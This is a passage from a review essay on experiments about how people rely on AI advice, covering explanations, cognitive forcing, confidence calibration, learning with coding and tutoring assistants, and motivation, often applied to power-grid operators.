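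Rejecting correct advice gets less attention, perhaps because it leaves the outcome as it would have been without AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Professional forecasters also gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Experience may therefore protect people against wrong advice partly by making them resistant to advice in general. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, however, the very experienced readers did as well as the others when the suggestions were correct.

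Under-reliance might also explain the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which. Newer models are considerably stronger, so the potential loss from rejecting good advice has grown.

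### Whether explanations cure over-reliance

Seeing why an AI reached its answer is supposed to help people notice when its reasoning is bad. Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw the words that had influenced it most, highlighted by how strongly they pointed towards each answer.

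With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance did not change significantly, at 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it. So the explanations helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. Under-reliance was the bigger problem in this experiment, and the explanations reduced it somewhat. Trust ratings barely differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

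Schemmer and colleagues collected earlier experiments, which had given conflicting results. Yang and colleagues found that highlighting the features behind an answer improved reliance, while Bansal and colleagues found that it made reliance worse. Wang and Yin tried four kinds of explanation, and only one helped. Some of this conflict comes from how researchers scored reliance. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. People who follow 60 of the right answers and reject 10 of the wrong ones score 70%. If a persuasive explanation then makes them follow every answer, they score 80%. The higher score makes their reliance look more appropriate, even though they no longer catch any of the AI's errors.

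This seems to be roughly what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that an AI draws from several kinds of data. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more inclined to follow the AI, with no measurable difference in this effect between right and wrong advice. Giving separate advice for each kind of data was riskier because it measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice.

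Examples can make explanations more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation, so the reduction could be trivial or severe.

Explanations from language models are fluent, which could make the problem worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment called *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when links to sources were provided or when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself. Both gave readers something to check, because a source may not support the answer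 and conflicting statements can't both be true.

That fits the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews why explanations have so rarely helped people and AI together outperform either alone. It argues that an explanation should be judged by whether it lets someone verify the answer. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't, because nobody can look up whether "luxurious" is a sign of fraud. For a switching plan, an explanation such as "this relieves the northern route" sounds plausible whether or not it is true. If the explanation instead lists the loadings after each possible failure, the operator can reproduce them in their own simulator and easily spot a false claim. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

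People don't necessarily use evidence when it is available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, so using the evidence may have made people more cautious, or people who were already cautious may have used it more. Reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in whether people followed them.

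Explanations in general therefore don't fix over-reliance. They can correct under-reliance, which helps if the AI is good. Explanations that let people check the AI's advice are the most likely to help them catch errors, but the evidence for this comes mostly from online tasks. A direct test would show grid operators the same flawed plans, supported either by persuasive text or by loadings they can reproduce.

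### Making people think before they accept

Explanations may fail because people don't read them closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggested in *To Trust or to Think* that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is and then follow its advice without studying each case. If so, changing the explanation will do little unless the interface also makes people think.

In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a warning when the AI's confidence was low. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs, which made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion,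 click a button to see it, or answer before seeing it and then revise.

The results were clearest for the first half of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% with cognitive forcing. People chose correctly 8% of the time with immediate suggestions, 27% with cognitive forcing and 49% with no AI, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

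Across all the pictures, however, forcing did not improve results. People removed the correct ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with immediate suggestions, compared with 42% without AI. Because wrong suggestions made up a quarter of the cases, the rise from 8% to 27% correct on those should have raised the total by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1, so people must have done worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly in roughly 67% of those cases instead of 72%. The forcing designs seem to have reduced over-reliance but slightly increased under-reliance.

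Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following one flawed switching plan could cause a blackout, while rejecting a good plan leads to some redispatch, a grid company should accept the trade-off. With a much more reliable AI, the same design would interrupt many good decisions for each bad one it prevented.

To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people high in this trait, forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard. But when the AI was wrong, the share who removed the correct ingredient rose almost equally in the two groups, from 8% to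 29% and from 9% to 26%. The difference in benefit appeared mainly when participants also had to pick the best replacement.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but overall they did not like or trust them significantly less. The dislike was concentrated among people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. They were less willing to use the system often (3.44 compared with 3.75) and trusted it less (3.56 compared with 3.89). It is surprising that these people objected, but perhaps they felt they would have thought about the decision without being forced to. An experienced grid operator might resent a compulsory delay for the same reason.

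Newer interventions designed for language models have had similar trouble. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment with 400 people who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. One version of the advice carried a permanent disclaimer, another highlighted the words the model was unsure of, and a third implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, apparently because they made people warier of all advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

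### Learning what the AI's confidence means

Another way to help people choose is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. This works only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Many systems are overconfident, so an operator who takes the figure literally will trust them too much. Even an informative figure may not help much. Henrique and Santos cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying confidence helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability but did not improve their decisions.

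People might still learn to correct for a misleading confidence figure. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 online participants. In each of 50 rounds, people watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's confidence and its guess about which colour was more common, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct. The two colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

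| AI's stated confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

In under ten minutes, participants learned to correct for an AI that was consistently too confident or not confident enough. Correcting for an AI whose confidence was reversed was much harder. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions.

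Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation in which *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the person's belief that the AI is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is how much weight the person gives to the stated confidence. When the AI states 50%, the last term is zero and only *b* matters. In the overconfident condition, *b* started at 0.62, so people at first believed an AI stating 50% was right about 65% of the time.

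After each round, people adjust *b* by a fraction of their surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus their belief. Suppose the AI states 50% and is wrong, and the person's belief was 0.65. The surprise is then −0.65. The estimated fraction for errors in this condition was 0.46, so *b* drops by about 0.30, to 0.32, and the person now believes that such an answer is right 58% of the time. By the end of the experiment, *b* had fallen to −1.9, which corresponds to a belief of 13%. People adjust *w* in a similar way. Those who never mastered the reversed condition barely changed *w* after errors, while successful learners changed it about 30 times as fast.

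This is the most encouraging result on trust so far, because it shows that people can adapt quickly to a flawed system if its flaws are consistent. But the conditions were close to ideal. The confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have reached 97% accuracy. Participants also received feedback after every round, which grid operators often lack. Unlike operators with a simulator, they could not check the answers themselves. If a control room simulated past plans to supply the missing feedback, it would also have to show operators how confident the AI had been in each plan.

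### Operators who choose when to use the aid

In most of these experiments, participants receive advice without asking for it. At work, operators often have to decide whether to consult a tool, and they can get this decision wrong. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, studied this with a simulated task in which people gathered evidence about ship movements and could use a machine-learning aid. They start from the observation that operators prefer to choose when to switch on such aids but seldom choose well, and tend to decide on too little evidence.

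Participants first had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily, so that they would experience what good practice achieves. Once they could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but still performed better than in trials without the aid. This suggests that people drift away from a good habit as soon as it becomes optional, but keep enough of it to be useful. However, comparing aided with unaided trials does not separate the benefit of the training from that of the aid itself. That would require a group with the same aid and the same freedom but no training.

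For grid operators, this kind of training could be a week in which they must simulate every AI plan before accepting it. Even if they still have the habit at the end of a session, they may not keep it through a busy winter.

### Frequent errors, short sessions and low stakes

Experimenters make the AI give wrong advice far more often than a company would tolerate, because they need enough cases to measure how people respond to it.

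| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Consequences of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Online workers | 8 of 16 | Loss of a 12-cent bonus |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | 3 of 12 | Lower chance of a $3 prize |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 12 of 40 | None for any patient |
| Li and Steyvers | Online workers | About half | Loss of a 1-cent bonus |

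Experiments with frequent AI errors overstate the total harm, even if people respond to each error as they would at work. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. That averages 62% with the experiment's 30% of wrong suggestions, but would average 77% with 5%. Sánchez's review also covers a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers with no more false alarms than standard reading by two radiologists, which found 73.8%. Radiologists can therefore be highly susceptible to wrong suggestions and still do better with AI, if the AI is good enough.

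People may also respond differently to each error at work. Participants who see an error every few minutes have more reason to stay suspicious than an operator whose AI has been right for months. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, ten right suggestions were enough to establish the system's credibility, and the effect of a thousand is unknown. Experiments of this kind therefore probably overstate the total damage from wrong advice, but they may understate how likely a professional is to follow a particular piece of it.

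Sessions are also short. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions took 15 minutes on average, and Li and Steyvers' took about nine. That is long enough to observe first impressions and some quick learning, but not to see whether people get used to a forcing design and start clicking through it.

The effect of low stakes is harder to predict. Henrique and Santos cite experiments by Wang, Lu and Yin suggesting that the stakes of a decision influence how people adjust their trust. A radiologist who knows that a woman's treatment depends on the reading may look longer at the image. But they may also have forty more images to read before lunch, and worry about having to justify themselves if they overrule the AI and are wrong.

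## Experiments on what people have learned once the AI is taken away

An operator can reject a flawed plan without learning anything that would help them plan alone. To measure learning, researchers have people practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) defines learning as *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₀ and *K*₁ are a person's unaided ability before and after practice. For example, suppose grid trainees who practise with an AI improve from 40% to 55% on an unaided simulator test, while those who practise alone improve from 40% to 65%. The AI would have reduced the first group's learning by 10 percentage points, however good their plans were during practice.

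Scores during practice with AI can be a misleading measure of learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help improved people's play in a game but did not reliably improve their later play without it. People who did better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people), perhaps because some had left the thinking to the AI. After the unaided games, people who had practised with AI rated their success higher than those who had never had it, so asking them how they had done would not have revealed the problem.

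Somebody also has to supervise the test, or people may use AI to take it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows students on an online mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI could easily solve with problems that it couldn't. Students' scores on the first group, relative to the second, fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. A school that saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought its students were learning more.

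### Engineers learning a new programming library

In the best-known trial with working professionals, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for doing several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a function that retrieves records even when some are missing. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Both groups had instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

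Shen and Tamkin had difficulty keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

Engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one trial in 100. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but with only 26 people in each group, a rough 95% range is 0.2 to 1.3. The loss is therefore probably real, but could be anywhere from small to very large.

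The group using the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time, but the group without it learned more.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose errors, and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it needs further testing, but their recordings suggest an explanation. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, compared with one for the typical engineer with AI. Some of these errors occur only if someone misunderstands how Trio works, so fixing them teaches the concept. A grid operator learns similarly when a switching action moves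 an overload to another line. Debugging is also the skill closest to catching a flaw in an AI's plan, so people who learn with AI may not develop the part of the skill they need to supervise it.

Results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| How the engineer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
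| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33% and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%. The second figure is barely above the 67% average for engineers who had no assistant, so thoughtful use seems to have avoided the loss without improving learning much.

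Even that is uncertain, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood similar libraries could have asked good conceptual questions and scored well anyway. The 86% also comes from just two people. One comparison suggests that thinking matters more than effort. Engineers who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored no better.

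It is also unclear how far the result applies to beginners. Anthropic's summary calls the participants mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers learned less about the new library when they used AI. A grid operator with fifteen years' experience who uses AI might likewise learn less than a colleague without it when a new cable or solar park changes how the grid behaves.

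### Giving the explanation without the answer

Researchers have to assign the form of help, instead of letting people choose it, to find out whether it matters. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) did so in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, a study of incidental learning, which is learning that happens as a by-product of doing something else. Participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards without it.

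Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

Learning = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 60% to 70% therefore has a gain of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If the score falls, the formula divides by the earlier score instead. Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 participants, each tested a different form of AI help. The last column below shows how much the same participants learned about other facts when they got no help and found out only whether their answer was right.

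| Form of AI help | Improvement while helped | Learning | Learning without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved decisions at the time, but people learned measurably more than they did with no help only when they got the explanation without a recommendation. A repeat of that experiment with new participants gave the same result. People who read only that avocados are fatty had to work out which meal that favoured, a step they could skip when the AI also told them which meal to pick.

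The middle row counts against plan-first procedures, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's and still learned nothing measurable from it. In another condition of the same experiment, people also answered first, but then found out whether they were right and read the same explanation. Their measured learning was 0.35. Both groups saw the explanation after their own attempt, but only the second group knew for certain whether they had been wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their answer more carefully than optional advice, or may have trusted the explanation more because it did not come from an AI.

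If people learned little because they weren't told whether their own answer was right, a grid operator who enters a plan and then sees a different one from the AI may also learn little from the comparison. The operator might learn more if the simulator also showed which line their plan would have overloaded. Experiments with meal questions can't show whether this would work, but a grid company could test it by giving some operators only the comparison and others the comparison with simulated results.

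The AI was always right in these experiments, so they can't show what people learn from a wrong explanation. The session typically took six minutes, and the final question tested a single fact. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design but to the recommended answer in the other designs, which may have affected what people read. The reasoning was also shorter than an operator's would be. Participants could get from "avocados are fatty" to the right meal in one step, but an operator would need many steps to get from "the northern route is full of wind power" to a switching plan. An operator given only that explanation might learn a lot, or might run out of time.

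### Software that chooses which help to give

Explanations might teach people more, while recommendations lead to quicker decisions, so a system could switch between them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train software to choose when to give each. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the most reward. The offline version learns from records of past sessions, so people aren't exposed to its early mistakes. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as someone who wants to become more flexible.

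The software chose its action based on the current state, which combined the person's need for cognition (high or low), the idea the question depended on (such as safety or the person's goal), whether the AI's answer was right, the person's record on that idea, and their score on some initial questions. With four ideas and two values for everything else, there were 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each, the software could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

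The reward was a weighted mix of two results:

*r* = (1 − *λ*) × *p* + *λ* × *d*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later correctly answer an unaided question about the same idea. Both are 0 otherwise. With *λ* = 0 the software optimizes only for the present decision, and with *λ* = 1 only for learning.

The records came from 142 people who had received the different kinds of help largely at random. From these, the software estimated how much reward each action brings in each state, a number called *Q*:

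new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (*r* + *γ* × best *Q* in the next state − old *Q*)

The learning rate *α* controls how far one observation moves the estimate, and *γ* controls how much later rewards count. When training for accuracy alone, Buçinca and colleagues set *γ* to 0. Suppose *Q* for showing a recommendation in some state is 0.60 and *α* is 0.1. If the next person in that state answers correctly, *Q* rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. If they answer wrongly, it falls to 0.54. After many passes through the records, the software picks the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

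Buçinca and colleagues then tested the resulting rules on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, people helped according to the rule trained for accuracy made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with this help, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone.

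This success depended on information that a real system would not have. The state included whether the AI's answer was right, and the learned rule withheld help mostly when that answer was wrong. A switching optimiser can at best estimate its chance of error, so a realistic version would achieve lower accuracy, by an amount that depends on how well calibrated the AI is.

Learning was harder to improve. People did not learn significantly more with the rule trained for learning than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation, in either experiment. In the first, people low in need for cognition did learn more with it than with the accuracy rule, but this advantage disappeared in the second, which had three times as many participants. The second experiment gave people only 15 practice questions instead of 21, which may have left too little time to learn. Buçinca and colleagues also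 point out that their explanations covered facts about exercises but not how to weigh one consideration against another. Grid operators need to learn this weighing too, because they can know that a coupler relieves a line without knowing how much extra switching that relief is worth.

The second experiment did find a difference between fixed forms of help among people low in need for cognition. They learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong, though the evidence for both effects was modest. In the first experiment, people's over-reliance was unrelated to how much they learned, with a correlation of 0.008. So a design that helps operators resist wrong advice won't necessarily teach them anything, and they may learn from a design that also makes them more likely to follow wrong advice. A company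 might therefore use explanations alone in simulator training, where mistakes are harmless, before trying them on a live shift.

It remains unclear who benefits most from explanations alone. In Gajos and Mamykina's data, people high in need for cognition learned more from such explanations than others did (0.39 compared with 0.26). Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations alone had an advantage over recommendations only among people low in this trait. They also found that when people could click a button for help, those low in need for cognition did so only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

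### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI assistant that gives answers with one that gives hints. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and a third had only books and notes. According to Fan's summary, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but pupils who had used it then scored 17% lower than the book group on an exam without AI. The hint version raised practice scores by 127%, but exam scores showed no detectable difference from the book group's.

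Three differences limit the comparison between pupils and operators. Pupils solve practice problems only to learn, whereas an operator's plan keeps the power on even if a machine wrote it. Pupils are also learning the method for the first time. Most importantly, teachers could write good hints because they knew the solutions, but nobody knows in advance the best answer to tomorrow's overload. A grid company could therefore copy the hint design in training with past cases, but less easily on a live shift.

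Other experiments find a similar split between asking for answers and asking for hints. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. After a short period with AI, people did worse without it and gave up more often than those who had never had it. According to Fan, the loss was concentrated among participants who had asked for solutions. Giving up is a problem even for skilled operators, because one who stops after two failed switching plans won't find the third.

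### Trials that found gains

Using AI can also improve what people know afterwards. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it in 35 minutes. Half the sessions allowed AI. Supervisors watched all the students, who took the knowledge tests without help.

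On the test straight afterwards, students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The test had five questions, so this is about one more right answer for every three students. A week later, the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The AI group also wrote better essays in that second session, when nobody had AI.

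This result may differ from Shen and Tamkin's partly because AI replaced different activities. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and their most common request was for an explanation. Engineers who delegated to AI skipped the work that would have taught them to debug. The two tests also measured different things. Students could learn what gene editing is from an assistant's explanation, but engineers needed practice to learn how to find a fault in a program.

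How students used AI also seemed to matter. Those who had AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but this advantage was gone a week later. They made up only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and had chosen to use AI this way. Students who used AI to help them understand the topic were, on average, still ahead of the group without AI a week later.

Results are mixed in trials with people closer to professional practice. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A trial registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, appears to describe the same study. The researchers planned to train the AI group in using the tool, repeat the tasks after three months and have raters judge the drafts without knowing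 who had used AI. The result is surprising if advice works like a worked example, because novices should then gain most. Senior lawyers may be better at recognising which parts of a draft are worth imitating. The training in using the tool may also have helped them.

In another trial, about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota worked through four tasks in sequence. The website Midwest Frontier AI reports that one group used AI from the start and the other only for final editing. The students who used AI early did better later, even without it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with one of the researchers. TaxProf Blog says more cautiously that early use did not interfere with later understanding. It adds that AI tended to improve weak drafts and make the best ones worse. That would be a reason to let experienced operators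 keep their own plan when the AI's revision looks no better.

In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, 45 first-year residents (doctors in specialist training) studied for an hour a day. One group used ChatGPT and spent one of those hours each week correcting its answers with a senior doctor. This group did better than those who used ChatGPT alone and those who used textbooks. A grid company could similarly have an experienced operator go through the week's AI plans with trainees.

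### How long the effects last

Delayed tests matter because practice that feels easy can produce good results on the day but little lasting knowledge. Having to remember, check and correct things makes practice harder but often makes learning last, so learning researchers call these demands "desirable difficulties". An immediate quiz can therefore underestimate what people gain from struggling alone, or overestimate what they gain from a well-designed course. *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course* tested a course that taught ultrasound residents by showing them how an AI's answers varied between views of the same thyroid. Residents who took the course were more accurate than a comparison group straight afterwards, but the trial could not establish that they were still more accurate four weeks later.

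Delayed tests have given conflicting results. In a trial by Barcaui that Fan reviews, 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower, whereas the students who had used AI in Contractor and Reyes's study were still slightly ahead after a week. Some of this disagreement may be noise from small samples. In a systematic review of 56 studies that Fan cites, only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

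Even when people are tested 45 days later, they have studied only briefly, while an operator plans every evening for years. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a one-hour trial can't predict the long-term result. Suppose that planning alone teaches an operator 10% of what they don't yet know each evening, and reviewing an AI's plan teaches 5%. After 10 evenings, an operator who plans alone has learned 65% of what there is to learn, and one who reviews the AI's plans has learned 40%. After 60 evenings, the first has learned over 99% and the second 95%, so the slower learning hardly matters.

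Suppose that operators also forget 2% of what they know each day. Their knowledge stops rising when forgetting cancels out learning, at *a*/(*a* + *f*), where *a* is the share learned and *f* the share forgotten. Operators who plan alone level off at 0.10/0.12 = 83%, and those who review AI plans at 0.05/0.07 = 71%, or at 33% if reviewing teaches only 1%. On a quiz after the first evening, the gap between planning and reviewing would be 5 points if reviewing teaches 5% and 9 points if it teaches 1%. The lasting gap would be 12 points in the first case and 50 in the second.

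Longer studies have so far been better at detecting a problem than at identifying its cause. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people practised verification with AI over several weeks. They were more accurate with help, but their accuracy before receiving it did not detectably improve from one session to the next, and their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) analyses competitive programmers' records and finds that newer users practised in a style consistent with AI help. According to Fan, this style predicted smaller gains in skill only among people who seemed to use AI as a substitute for their own work. The programmers were not randomly assigned to practise this way, so the records can't show that AI caused the difference.

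All these trials also involved people learning something new, so they can't show whether AI advice weakens the skills of experienced operators, who already know how to plan and may need only occasional practice to stay competent.

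## Experiments on motivation

Operators continue to learn on the job only if they keep making an effort. Several experiments have examined whether AI help makes people less willing to do so. Most participants were students or people paid to take part online.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and the freedom to stop

Most researchers measure motivation by asking people about it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) used a short version of a standard questionnaire, the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory. Participants answered four questions on how interesting and enjoyable the task was, four on how competent they felt and four on how much choice they had. Only the questions about interest and enjoyment measure intrinsic motivation. In self-determination theory, competence and autonomy are needs that sustain it, so a design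 could make people feel they have more choice without making the task more interesting or enjoyable.

Questionnaires can also miss boredom that people readily describe in conversation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI assistant's conversations with students. In workshops, the tutors called this task repetitive and boring, but their questionnaire answers showed no clear difference in how stimulating they found it compared with the rest of their job.

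Researchers can measure motivation by recording behaviour, such as how long people spend on a decision or how many alternatives they try, instead of relying on self-reports. However, these measures can't separate interest from conscientiousness, since a bored operator may still check plans carefully.

A third approach is to let people stop. In Liu's experiments, participants could skip any problem, and nothing, including their pay, depended on correct answers. Liu treats skipping as a sign of low motivation, independent of ability. This interpretation seems too strong, because people also skip problems that look too hard for them, and people on fixed pay finish sooner by skipping.

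Experiments on paid volunteers could also miss an effect on motivation that would appear in people who chose their profession because they like it. In an online study in *Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work*, researchers deliberately frustrated participants' psychological needs, but this did not change how far participants did the task for reasons of their own. One possible explanation is that they had come mainly for the money and had little interest to lose.

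### Inspecting snowshoes with an AI

*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, by Passalacqua and colleagues, reports the most comprehensive experiment on motivation in an operator-like task. They recruited 102 undergraduates to act as the last worker on a snowshoe assembly line in a French training factory. Each student received 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had a defect. The student inspected each snowshoe, recorded whether it was defective, and finished assembling it if it seemed sound.

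The researchers randomly assigned the students to train in one of three ways:

- Without AI.
- With partial automation, where the AI suggested a verdict and the student decided. It missed one of the six defects, and students knew in advance that it was 83% reliable.
- With full automation, where the AI decided and was always right.

Everyone then inspected another 30 snowshoes without AI. Equipment faults left usable data from 100 students.

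| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy in training | Higher with partial than with full automation |
| Finding the task worthwhile (identified regulation) | Higher with partial than with full automation |
| Intrinsic motivation | No significant difference |
| Feeling of competence | No significant difference; high in all groups |
| Self-reported absorption, energy and mood | No significant difference |
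| Steadiness of movement, from a sensor vest | Steadiest with partial automation, least steady with full |
| Defect detection afterwards, without AI | Worse after full than after partial automation |
| Speed afterwards, without AI | No significant difference |

The paper's conclusion that partially automated AI enhanced motivation needs qualifying. Students with partial automation did not find the work significantly more interesting, and they saw more point in it only in comparison with students with full automation. Neither AI group differed significantly from the group without AI in autonomy or in how worthwhile they found the task.

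The two questionnaire differences could also be due to chance. The researchers compared the groups on 13 measures of needs, motivation and engagement. If the measures were independent and AI had no effect, at least one would still show a significant difference about half the time. The difference in movement is too large to be due to chance. The researchers interpret steady movement as engagement, but students whose AI had already decided may have moved less evenly simply because they did not have to inspect anything.

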